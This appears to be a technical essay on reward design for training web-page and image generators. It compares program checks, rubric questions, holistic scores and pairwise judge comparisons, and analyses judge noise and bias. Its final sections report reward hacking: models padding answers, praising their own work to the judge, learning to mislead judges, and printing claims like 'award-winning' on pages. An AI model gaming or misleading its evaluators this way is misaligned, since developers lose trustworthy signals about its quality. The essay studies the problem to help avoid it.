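Gao's team trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward, and compared how the resulting pages looked. The Visual score in the table runs from 0 to 100.

| Training of the 8B model | Visual score |
| --- | --- |
| Example pages only, no reinforcement learning | 65.9 |
| Program checks without layout and whitespace | 66.6 |
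| All six program checks | 68.1 |
| Program checks and a holistic rating | 68.9 |
| Program checks and image similarity | 70.5 |
| Program checks and questions from the graph, summed before normalisation | 70.7 |
| Program checks and questions written without the graph | 72.6 |
| Program checks and questions from the graph | 75.8 |

Adding the holistic rating to the program checks raised the score by less than one point, while adding the questions from the graph raised it by almost eight. About two thirds of that gain disappeared when the rewards were summed first, but the scores for verifiable content barely changed.

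The researchers attribute the poor result of the holistic rating partly to its instability. That is plausible, but the experiment compares trained models and never scores the same page twice, so it can't separate noise from other causes. Two of the comparisons suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Image similarity is a fixed calculation with no judge noise, yet it finished more than five points behind the questions from the graph. The two question lists both used yes/no answers but differed by three points, so the content of the questions evidently matters too.

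The Visual score may also favour models trained on questions, because it is a checklist. A VLM answers an average of 36 yes/no questions per page, which are written from the prompt without the reference image. The score's ranking of two pages matched human preference in about 81% of comparisons, rising to 94% when the scores differed by at least 15 points and falling to 67% when they differed by less than 5. Even a long checklist is therefore not very reliable for ranking the similar pages in a typical GRPO group.

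### Which questions should count most

A plain pass rate gives every question the same weight, including those that don't distinguish between the rollouts in a group. In Yazdani's text tasks, 52% to 81% of the criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group. If the same were true of AesCode, only about three to seven of its 14 questions would distinguish between the pages in a group.

Yazdani and colleagues borrow a solution from educational testing, where some exam questions are harder than others and some separate strong students from weak ones more sharply. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, gives each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. For an output of quality z,

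probability of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the question, and training updates it as the model improves. The reward is the value of z that best explains the output's full pattern of passes and fails, combined with a mild prior assumption that quality is near zero.

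Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A page that fails only the hard question and a page that fails only the easy one both have a pass rate of two thirds. The first gets a reward of 0.34 and the second gets 0.25, because a page that passes the two harder questions is unlikely to fail the easy one.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than GRPO with fixed weights. With two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the gain may not be reliable. In tests with artificial errors, the method preserved the correct advantages better than a plain pass rate when the errors affected only some criteria, but slightly worse when they were spread evenly over all of them.

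It has a more practical use in choosing which questions to ask. The researchers used only the most informative half of the criteria for each group, which roughly halved the number of judge calls, and the result was within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full list. This would help a developer who keeps errors independent by sending each question in a separate call.

Under the model, all the questions measure one underlying quality, and a better output is more likely to pass each of them. This assumption is reasonable for questions about clipped text and overlapping cards, but doubtful for a question about a regular grid, since a more original page might be more likely to fail it.

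AesCode ties each question to part of the page but applies the resulting advantage to all of the page's code. For mathematics problems, Xie and colleagues instead apply each rubric item's reward only to the reasoning step it concerns. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 72.5%, from 69.0% when the same rubric was used as one score. A page generator could similarly apply the reward from a question about the page's cards only to the code for those cards, though faults such as overlap often involve several parts of the code at once.

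### Rewarding only the tests or only the looks

WebUIProof shows what can happen when a developer leaves out one side of the judgement. Tsai and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, the older method that uses a critic, to train models on three combined rewards: a VLM's score for the screenshot (weight 0.6), an agent's success in using the page (0.3), and an automatic analysis of the code (0.1). They also trained models with each reward alone.

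Trained with only the visual reward, the model produced attractive pages that often didn't work, while training with only the interaction reward produced working pages that looked very basic. The interaction tests may have contributed to the basic look, because the agent invents them from whatever is on the page. It finds the buttons and fields, proposes actions for them, and reports the share that succeed, so a page with one working button can get full marks. A fixed list of required functions would make it harder for the model to earn points by leaving things out.

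Changing the weights moved the result between these extremes. As the researchers shifted weight from looks to interaction, the share of pages on which every proposed action succeeded rose from about 28% to 37%, and the share that built successfully rose from about 58% to 64%. Pages looked best when the visual score had a weight of 0.8.

The visual reward still improved function, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on the main benchmark from 26.1% to 38.8%. The full combination of rewards raised it to 41.8%. One reason is that a page with a visible error message or a blank screen gets a visual score of zero, so the visual reward also trains the model to write code that runs. The reward curve was noisy with the visual judge alone and rose more clearly once the agent's tests were included. The clearer rise may reflect a steadier reward, but the combined reward also included components that were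 easier to improve.

### What a checklist leaves out

One objection is that narrow questions, like pass/fail tests, cover only a design's parts and their arrangement, so they may push a model towards safe, generic work even if it doesn't deliberately game the list.

AesCode's remaining failures give some support to this objection. The table shows how often the larger, 32-billion-parameter version and GPT-5.5 failed the same way in at least two of three attempts at a prompt.

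| Failure | Prompts tested | AesCode-32B | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content runs well outside the canvas | 300 | 4.3% | 34.7% |
| A connected structure, such as a timeline, doesn't hold together | 46 | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| An icon or similar element is hard to recognise | 30 | 23.3% | 3.3% |

The trained model is far ahead on overflow, which a program measures directly. The judgement of a timeline may depend on one or two questions out of 14, and the rules forbid questions about what an icon depicts. On the 46 prompts with connected structures, AesCode-32B passed about 95% of the questions about individual relations but only 75% of those about the whole structure. The reward isn't the only possible cause of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.5 may have learned more about drawing icons and planning diagrams.

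For evaluation, Gao's team partly returned to broad judgement. Five of the yes/no questions in the final checklist are about whether the page's colour, typography, composition, components and overall development already meet the standard of finished professional work. A page that is only safe or generic fails. These questions belong to the Style part of the Visual score, on which AesCode-32B got 56.0 and GPT-5.5 got 57.9, although both scored about 90 for layout. Such a strict standard would be less useful as a training reward, because pages in the same group would often get the same score.

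In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a front-end design evaluator that kept the broad criteria. A Claude model scored each page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Design quality meant that the page felt like a coherent whole with its own mood, and originality meant visible creative choices instead of templates and stock components. The engineer gave these two criteria the most weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland pages. The engineer also calibrated the evaluator with example designs and detailed score breakdowns, which brought its scores closer to the engineer's taste and reduced drift between rounds.

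The evaluator browsed the live page, scored it and wrote a critique, which a second agent used to revise the page or start again. This continued for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the ninth round produced a polished dark landing page. In the tenth, the second agent discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms. The gallery would have scored much lower on a list of questions about the placement of the ninth page's heading and cards.

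The example shows that broad criteria can leave room for originality, but not that they would work as a training reward. Anthropic's evaluator guided revisions through prompts and didn't change the model's parameters, and the account gives no figures for noise. The engineer sometimes preferred a design from a middle round to the last one. A person can choose that earlier design, but in GRPO every score affects the update. The broad phrase "museum quality" also pushed the designs towards a similar look.

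A training reward could combine the two approaches by adding a separate originality score, calibrated with examples, to the program checks and narrow questions. Normalising this score separately would stop the other rewards from outweighing it, but would also magnify the noise in the judge's scores whenever the pages in a group were about equally original. If a developer can repeat the scoring for only one part of the reward, the originality score probably needs it most.

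## Comparing designs instead of scoring them

Originality is hard to score from 0 to 100, but a judge can also look at two bakery pages together and pick the more original one, without deciding what a 72 means. Human designers also interpret rating scales in different ways, so Jung and colleagues asked their experts to choose between sites instead of rating them. Each expert picked the site they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and ties weren't allowed. GRPO still needs a number for each page, so a developer who uses comparisons has to convert the verdicts into scores.

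### From verdicts to a reward

The simplest number is the win rate within the group. Every page meets every other page once, and with G pages in the group,

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (G − 1)

The table applies this to the four bakery pages from the beginning. In the last two columns, B and C tie because the judge doesn't produce a clear winner between them.

| Page | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates | Win rate if B and C tie | Advantage if B and C tie |
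| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 78 | +1.4 | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B | 72 | +0.2 | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 70 | −0.2 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 64 | −1.4 | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

Win rates keep the order of the pages but not the distances between their scores. A and B are 6 points apart and B and C are only 2 points apart, but the gap in win rate is the same for both pairs. This also limits the damage from an outlier. When page B timed out and scored zero, the other three pages, including D, all got positive advantages. With win rates, B would come last, and D would still get a negative advantage.

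A developer can also compare each page with fixed references, such as designs chosen as good examples, and use the share of comparisons it wins as its reward. This reward can show progress over time, whereas the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good the pages become. But the reward depends on which references the developer chooses, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out.

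If pages in a group face different opponents, a strength model can allow for that. The Bradley-Terry model gives each page a rating, R, and assumes that

probability that page i beats page j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable. The 400 is a convention from chess, and it means that a page rated 200 points above another should win 76% of the time. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), a training method for reasoning problems, uses such ratings because it compares each newly finished answer with only the best, median and worst so far, so raw win rates would depend partly on which opponents each answer faced. A page with no losses has no best rating, since a higher one always fits slightly better. This will happen often in a group of four. TrueSkill, the model that Jung and colleagues used, avoids the problem by starting every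 competitor from the same prior estimate.

The methods differ most in how many judge calls they need.

| Reward | Calls for G pages | 4 pages | 8 pages | 16 pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score per page | G | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | G(G − 1) / 2 | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | G(G − 1) | 12 | 56 | 240 |
| Best, median and worst so far, one order | 3G − 6 | 6 | 18 | 42 |
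| Four references, both orders | 8G | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Tournaments are another way to reduce the number of calls to the judge. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests five tournament formats and uses comparing every pair as the standard for judging the formats that need fewer calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to write long texts, compares small groups of answers over several rounds. Compared with training on every pair, it used 21 calls per prompt instead of 28, took 68 hours instead of 89, and scored 6 points higher. The higher score is probably due to the format of the comparisons or chance differences between runs, since making fewer comparisons can't explain it.

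### What a comparison removes

When a judge compares two pages in the same call, its strictness affects both and cancels out. If it scores them in separate calls and is 5 points stricter in one, it can score the worse page higher. Suppose strictness varies between calls with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each page's score also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Separate scores then misorder two pages that are 4 points apart 31% of the time, and a direct comparison does so 17% of the time.

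*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested comparing and scoring with the same judges on generated images and videos. Qwen3-VL 8B agreed with people on 83.7% of pairs of edited images when it compared the two images, and on 58.3% when it scored them separately. For images generated from text, agreement was 60.5% with comparing and 49.1% with scoring. The verdicts were also steadier with comparing. Over five runs on the edited images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for comparisons and 0.58 for the winners implied by separate scores.

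Part of that difference probably comes from equal scores, which don't pick a winner. UnifiedReward, a reward model that had already learned to score images, gained much less from comparing. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points on two image tests and fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on the edited images, though comparing helped more on videos. Comparing therefore seems to help most when the judge is poor at using a scale.

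Comparing two designs doesn't cancel a judge's bias towards a feature that only one of them has. A judge that overrates dark gradients will overrate the page with the gradient in every such comparison.

### Judging both orders

Putting two designs in one prompt adds a source of error, because the judge may favour one position. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. *Think Before You Score* reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave contradictory verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the two images swapped places, although its accuracy was similar in both orders. Similar accuracy does not show that a judge is consistent, since one that always chose the first image would be right half the time in either order and contradict itself on every pair.

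The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. A page gets the win if it wins both times, and if the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie. Suppose the judge adds 3 points to whichever page comes first. If page A is 6 points better than page B, it wins in both orders. If B and C are only 2 points apart, whichever comes first wins, so they tie. Judging both orders keeps the result from favoring either page, but the judge still can't separate pages whose difference is smaller than the advantage of coming first.

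Judging a pair in both orders doesn't remove random errors. If two pages are equally good and each verdict is a coin flip, the two verdicts agree half the time, and one page gets an undeserved win. More votes don't necessarily help. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) compares pairs of web apps in four rounds, two in each order, and takes the majority, with a 2–2 split as a tie. Four coin flips produce a majority for one side 62.5% of the time. The share of votes would be a safer reward than the majority, because 3–1 would then count for less than 4–0.

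Li and colleagues forbid ties in each call and record one afterwards if the judge's verdicts conflict when the image order changes. When they let Qwen3-VL 8B call ties itself, it did so on almost 40% of the image pairs for which people had a clear preference, and it picked the right winner on only 54.9% of all such pairs. Without the option it was right on 83.9%. Random guesses on the ties would have raised its accuracy to only about 74%, so the tie option evidently hid useful preferences. However, a judge that must choose also names a winner for every pair that people called equal, whereas Qwen3-VL 8B did so for 35% of them when ties were allowed.

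Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Separate scores can't produce one. If three pages are equally good and each verdict is random, with even odds, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle can also appear if the judge compares colour in one pair and layout in the next. Win rates sensibly give the three pages equal rewards, while a knockout tournament would pick a winner that depends on the draw.

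### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

A verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is, and the difference can be small. In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges' own average scores for the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge. Yet the judges usually named a winner, and their verdicts were fairly stable. Yagubyan calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and concludes that comparisons can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts.

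"Nonexistent" is probably too strong for most questions. Each average comes from 50 scores with a noise of about 0.6, so chance alone would make two equal answers differ by about 0.1. The measured gaps are two to four times as large. Yagubyan found no significant difference between the two sets of answers as a whole, but that test can miss real differences when they favour one set on some questions and the other set on others. Most scores were also above 9, which left little room for better answers to score higher.

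A better reading is that comparisons detect small differences well but reveal little about their size. With a gap of 0.36 and noise of 0.6, one pair of scores would put the favoured answer ahead only about two thirds of the time, which is much less consistent than the comparison verdicts. But an answer that is barely better gets the same win as one that is better by 3 points.

### Image and interface generators trained on comparisons

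In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on win rates. For each prompt, the generator made eight images and a judge compared all 28 pairs. They argue against scoring images separately because similar images get nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. In earlier training on UnifiedReward's scores, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. With another scoring model, HPSv2, they became heavily oversaturated after about 160 steps.

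The table compares four versions of the generator. UniGenBench measures how well images match their prompts, and the aesthetic score comes from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 61.30 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 6.31 |
| Win rates calculated from those scores | 64.32 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 6.52 |

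The third row is the most informative because it keeps the scoring model and changes only the form of the reward. This change reduced the drift towards dark images but added only 0.7 points on the benchmark. The other 5.1 points came with a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which was given two images at a time. Wang and colleagues call the switch to relative rewards the key to stability, and the images support this, but the new judge contributed more to the benchmark gain.

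They also argue that win rates are more informative than scores because win rates spread out more. That doesn't follow, because win rates spread out even when the images are equally good. If every verdict on eight such images is a coin flip, the win rates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking.

The comparisons tolerated errors well. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the benchmark score fell only to 67.92. Each image takes part in seven comparisons, so its win rate averages out some of the errors, as averaging repeated scores would. The experiment gave this advantage only to the comparisons, which used 112 judge requests per training step while the scores used 32. With 112 requests, the judge could have scored each image three times. Because the judge ran the requests in parallel, the extra ones raised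 the judging time per step only from 3 seconds to 7.

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to rebuild web pages from screenshots. A judge sees the target and two attempts, and rates how closely each attempt matches the target. The attempt with the higher rating wins, and a tie counts as half a win. A page that fails to render gets a reward of −1. Any other page gets 1 plus its number of wins, except that when the model is revising an earlier draft, a page that looks less like the target than the draft did gets 0.

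When both started from the same model, training on comparisons produced better revisions than training on separate scores. On real web pages, separate scores gave no consistent improvement. Here too, the judge matters as much as the format. Before fine-tuning, the judge, GLM-4.5V, agreed with people on only 62% of 100 comparisons. After fine-tuning on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it agreed on 94%, so the comparison reward benefited from a specially trained judge. The comparisons took only 2.2% of training time, because generating and rendering the pages took much longer. This task also has a target to match, unlike an open design brief.

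### Training a model to paint watercolours

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), published in September, describes a reward without such a target. It follows a recipe by the designer Surya Narreddi, whose video of paintings by a language model had spread widely in August. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, writes a JavaScript program that paints a peach hibiscus. It may use only 10 of the 47 functions in p5.brush, a library that imitates how pigment bleeds into paper. A browser runs the program, and the reward has four parts:

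reward = 0.05 × valid program + 0.05 × length + 0.60 × pairwise judge + 0.30 × HPSv3

The first part checks that the program runs, puts paint on the canvas and doesn't cheat, for example by writing text for the judge. The second part slightly favours longer programs. The HPSv3 model predicts how much people in general would like an image. The pairwise judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, is meant to represent the taste of one person, the engineer who ran the experiment.

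That taste comes from a pool of 178 reference paintings. Four open models painted them from photographs of hibiscus flowers, revising their work over three rounds of criticism from a vision model. The engineer rated every finished painting by hand and sorted the chosen ones into "love" and "okay" tiers. At each training step, the software draws two references from each tier. The judge compares each new painting with all four, in both orders, and the painting's score is the share of the eight comparisons it wins. Narreddi used only the top tier. The engineer added the easier "okay" tier so that a weak model would sometimes win, since a group that loses every comparison gets no guidance from the judge.

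The engineer trained three versions with different weights, making eight paintings per step.

| Run | Weight of judge | Weight of HPSv3 | Steps | Average reward, first third | Average reward, last third | Gain | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 | +0.27 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| HPS-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 | +0.24 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
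| HPS-only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 | +0.13 | – |

The rewards aren't comparable between runs because each run adds up different things, and the last run was also shorter. It is easier to compare the shares of comparisons won, which are in HuggingEnvs' model cards for *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* and *watercolour-grpo-hps-led*. The model with half as much weight on the judge ended up winning more often against the pool. One run of each kind can't establish a rule, but putting more weight on a noisy reward evidently doesn't guarantee more progress on it.

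The more weight the judge had, the lower the reward started and the more unevenly it rose. In the judge-led run, the reward barely moved for the first 30 steps. Some of the unevenness comes from chance in the judge's verdicts. If a painting is evenly matched with its references and each verdict is a coin flip, its share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.18. This contributes noise to the reward with a standard deviation of 0.11 at a weight of 0.60, and 0.05 at a weight of 0.30. Nobody measured the judge's actual noise, and Hugging Face lists scoring the same image twice among the things to try next.

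The references drawn at each step also affected the reward curve. In the judge-led run, the average reward fell by half a point between steps 11 and 12, although the paintings looked about equally good. Hugging Face attributes most of the drop to the references drawn at step 12, which were the strongest set of the run. The effect mostly cancelled out in training, because all eight paintings in a step were judged against the same four references and GRPO compared their rewards only with each other. It would not cancel out if the references were so strong that every painting lost every comparison, since the judge's part of the reward would then be the same for all of them. Periodically judging paintings against a fixed set of references would show progress more reliably.

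Technical failures did more direct harm. When a render timed out or a scoring model didn't respond, the failure was counted as a zero in the reward. This affected about 1.5% of paintings overall and 5.2% in the worst run. At the higher rate, about a third of all groups of eight would contain at least one false zero. If the other seven paintings scored 0.70, the failed one would get an advantage of −0.61 and the others +0.09 each, whatever their quality. Rendering took 69 to 96 seconds and the limit was 90, so an ordinary painting could time out. The engineer changed the software to exclude these failures from the group.

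Judge noise also did not cause the early failures. The engineer replaced the reference pool, removed randomness from the renderer and switched off the judge, and the reward stayed flat each time. It began to rise after four changes to the training settings, including raising the learning rate and no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division had caused one rejected program to shrink the differences between all the other paintings in its group.

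The comparisons seemed to change what the model learned. In the HPS-only run, about three quarters of the gain came from fewer failures, such as nearly blank canvases, and the good paintings hardly improved. HPSv3 seemed to give little extra reward once a painting had petals and a stem. In the two runs with the judge, the good paintings kept improving by the reward's measure, and the painted area roughly doubled. A painting that already looks like a flower can still lose to a better one, so the model still has something to learn. However, "better" here means closer to the pool, and no independent panel compared the results.

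The paintings also grew more alike within each run. In the HPS-only run, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group fell from 0.26 to 0.15, according to HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*. The engineer blames a pool with one subject, but the pool can't be the only cause, because this run didn't use it and, to the engineer's eye, converged the most. Design models repeat themselves even without such training. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models pairs of briefs with the same goal but different products, such as two dashboards for different businesses. On a scale where 1 means completely different, the models' two designs differed by 0.58 on average and human designers' by 0.90. A reward that compares each page with a few favourites doesn't encourage more variety unless the favourites themselves vary.

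### When comparisons help and when they hide uncertainty

Comparisons are worth the extra calls when a judge's separate scores bunch together or drift between calls, but it still picks the same page whichever order the two are shown in. In a fair test, both methods get the same number of calls. For a group of eight pages, 56 calls are enough to compare every pair in both orders or to score each page seven times. The developer can then check which method agrees better with people on groups of pages from the model being trained. If the judge is as steady as PixelBench's, averaging seven scores leaves only 0.8 points of noise, and comparisons are unlikely to beat that. They are more likely to do better than scores when the judge gives most pages a 4 out of 5.

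If swapping the order of the two pages changes the judge's pick on most pairs in a group, the judge can't distinguish those pages. Counting the conflicting pairs as ties preserves some of that uncertainty, and skipping the group avoids training on the few wins that remain. Judging each pair only once and not allowing ties discards the uncertainty and produces a winner for every pair, even among eight equally good pages.

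Stable verdicts can mislead too, because repeating a comparison doesn't show how small the difference between two pages is. Suppose two pages are equally good, but the judge reliably gives 2 extra points for a dark gradient. Separate scores of 72 and 70 at least show that the difference is small, and a developer can keep the gradient's effect on training small by not dividing by the standard deviation. In a comparison, the page with the gradient wins whichever page is shown first, and it gets the largest reward available.

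## Errors that remain when the noise is gone

Suppose a judge gives exactly 80 points to any page with a purple gradient and scores every other page correctly. It has no noise, so repeated scoring would leave its scores unchanged. For four bakery pages, it might give these results:

| Page | Purple gradient | True quality | Score on every call | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | 75 | 75 | −0.30 |
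| B | No | 70 | 70 | −1.51 |
| C | Yes | 60 | 80 | +0.90 |
| D | Yes | 50 | 80 | +0.90 |

Training makes pages like the two worst ones more likely. Once the model puts a purple gradient on every page, every page scores 80, so all the advantages are zero and the updates stop. The reward curve rises and then settles at a high level, as it would in a successful run.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

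In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured consistency and correctness on the same 300 text answers. Two small open models scored each answer three times, from 0 to 100, and nine people also rated the answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error | Average overrating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% of answers | 0.28 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
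| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% of answers | 0.34 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

The human raters agreed unusually well, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so differences between people don't explain the judges' poor results. Both judges are small and old, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current judges of web pages. They do show that a repeatability test can reveal little about correctness.

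Sunkavalli found the same pattern with stronger judges in the essay-grading audit. At a temperature of 0.7, a single score had a reliability of at least 0.8 for nine of the 12 judges, and the other three needed two scores to reach that level. But the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, on a scale of 1,000. Averaging more scores from one of these judges reduces the noise but leaves that judge's own bias in place. The differences in strictness didn't show up in the judges' correlations with human scores, which all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

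A judge's strictness alone does no harm in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. The audit's breakdown of the variance shows the errors that remain. The standard deviations below are calculated from the published variances.

| Source of variation in the Portuguese essay scores | Standard deviation | Do repeats reduce it? | Does subtracting the group mean remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
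| A judge's overall strictness | 64 points | No | Yes |
| A judge's own view of particular essays | 59 points | No | No |
| Noise between repeats | 43 points | Yes | No |

Averaging three scores would reduce the noise from 43 to 25 points but leave the 59 points in the row above unchanged. Some of those 59 points may not be errors, because they measure how far a judge differs from the rest of the panel, and the panel can be wrong.

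Calibration against human scores has a similar limit. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average, which lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. The correction adjusted each judge's overall strictness but not how it scored essays relative to each other, so it would have no effect in GRPO.

### Do judges match people on web design?

Published results seem to conflict on how closely model judges agree with human experts. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered pairs of outputs the same way as front-end engineers in 90.95% of cases. The outputs were web pages, games and graphics that six models had written for 280 requests. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model judge, GPT-4.1, matched experts on 70.3% of 654 pairs of web apps, while a human judge matched them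 on 84.6%. The paper concludes that model judges cannot yet replace people.

Differences in the judges' ability can't explain the gap, because *WebDevJudge* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the experts on only 65.8% of pairs. The two tests differ in several other ways.

Ties account for part of the remaining error. The experts in *WebDevJudge* called 109 of the 654 pairs equal, so a judge that always named a winner could score at most 83%. If GPT-4.1 never called a tie, its score of 70.3% would mean it was right on 84% of the pairs that had a winner.

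The judges in *ArtifactsBench* and *WebDevJudge* also had different instructions and evidence. The *ArtifactsBench* judge had the code, a checklist written for each task, and three screenshots taken before, during and after an interaction. In the main *WebDevJudge* test, judges had the code, one screenshot and a general list of criteria. Those judges also took wording too literally. One rejected a page because a rating row was labelled "Presentation" instead of "Demonstration", although the row served the same purpose.

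Access to the code matters for training, because many reward judges receive only screenshots. When Li and colleagues withheld the code, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 60.6%. In a separate *ArtifactsBench* test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 74.9% from images alone. The 90.95% figure therefore shouldn't be used to justify a reward based only on screenshots.

**The human reference** may matter most. In *ArtifactsBench*, engineers rated each output separately, and using the median rating as the reference removes some individual taste. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, used single votes instead. They collected 6,858 votes from people who had requested a website and tried two versions of it, and left out ties. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code, 67.6% from the code and a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of an agent using each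 site.

People don't predict such votes very well either, even though guessing scores 50%. For *WebDevJudge*, two experts reviewed 100 pairs that users had already voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 77.4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of websites are different, but it suggests that a good part of the missing 31% is a matter of individual taste.

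Hong and colleagues handled this problem best. They had ten raters with professional art backgrounds rank the 12 artworks for each *PixelBench* task. They then left out one rater at a time and compared that rater's ranking and the ranking from the judge, GPT-6 Astra, with the average ranking of the other nine. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.465 to 0.649 for the raters and was 0.554 for the judge, higher than three of the raters. Other judges did worse. Claude Opus 5 at a low reasoning setting beat only one rater, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat none.

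Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.554 means the same order on about 78% of pairs, so the results can be set side by side:

| Source | Judge | Human reference | Agreement on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ArtifactsBench* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median rating by several engineers | 91% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Experts with written criteria, ties included | 70% |
| Chi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | One user's vote, ties excluded | 69% |
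| Hong and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Average ranking by nine professionals | About 78% |
| Hong and colleagues | One held-out professional | Average ranking by the other nine | About 73% to 82% |

A very strong current judge is probably about as good as one professional at ranking still images made by different models. Nobody has shown the same for interactive websites. Chi's team used inexpensive judges, so their result doesn't show what the best current models could do.

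Agreement on the ranking of models is higher still. *ArtifactsBench* scored 94.4% for agreement with the order of models on a public voting site, and *PixelBench* reported a correlation of 0.958. Averages over many tasks can agree this well even if the judge is wrong about a fifth of individual pairs. None of these tests compared several pages that one model made for the same brief, as GRPO does, and agreement in that case is probably lower.

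### How training exploits a stable error

A benchmark tests a judge on outputs that already exist. In training, the model keeps producing new ones, and whatever the judge overrates becomes more common. A flaw that affects one page in a hundred at the start can therefore affect most pages by the end.

Length is the best-documented case. In the medical experiments behind RaRE, Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and a different judge each time. The table shows how long the model's answers became under each judge, where the limit was about 4,000 characters.

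| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers that reached the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% |

The version with the length penalty scored 0.314 on the health benchmark and the version without it scored 0.296, so the extra text evidently wasn't needed. Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, since a medical question may need a thorough reply. The limit may also have hurt the longest answers by cutting them off.

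Models can also learn to address the judge directly. *Vero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that early versions praised their own answers, for example by stating that the answers met all the requirements. Stricter instructions, with a penalty for such comments, stopped this.

Other exploits are harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained chat models with rewards from the smaller judges and used the large judge only to monitor progress.

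When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising but the large judge's scores eventually fell. The decline came later with the larger of the small judges. Rubrics and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it. These judges had agreed closely with the large judge on a fixed set of answers, so that test didn't predict the decline.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose along with the training reward. But when the researchers read the most successful model's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of answering the requests. Better judges had made this problem harder to detect without removing it. The same outputs also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge.

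### What exploitation looks like in design

A page generator rewarded from screenshots could add whatever the judge associates with effort, such as more sections, cards, badges and gradients. It could also praise its own work on the page, for example by writing "award-winning accessible design" in the footer. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates slides and interactive lessons, gives its visual judges only rendered images and records of automated tests, so they don't see the model's account of its own work in its reply. They would still see any claims printed on the page.

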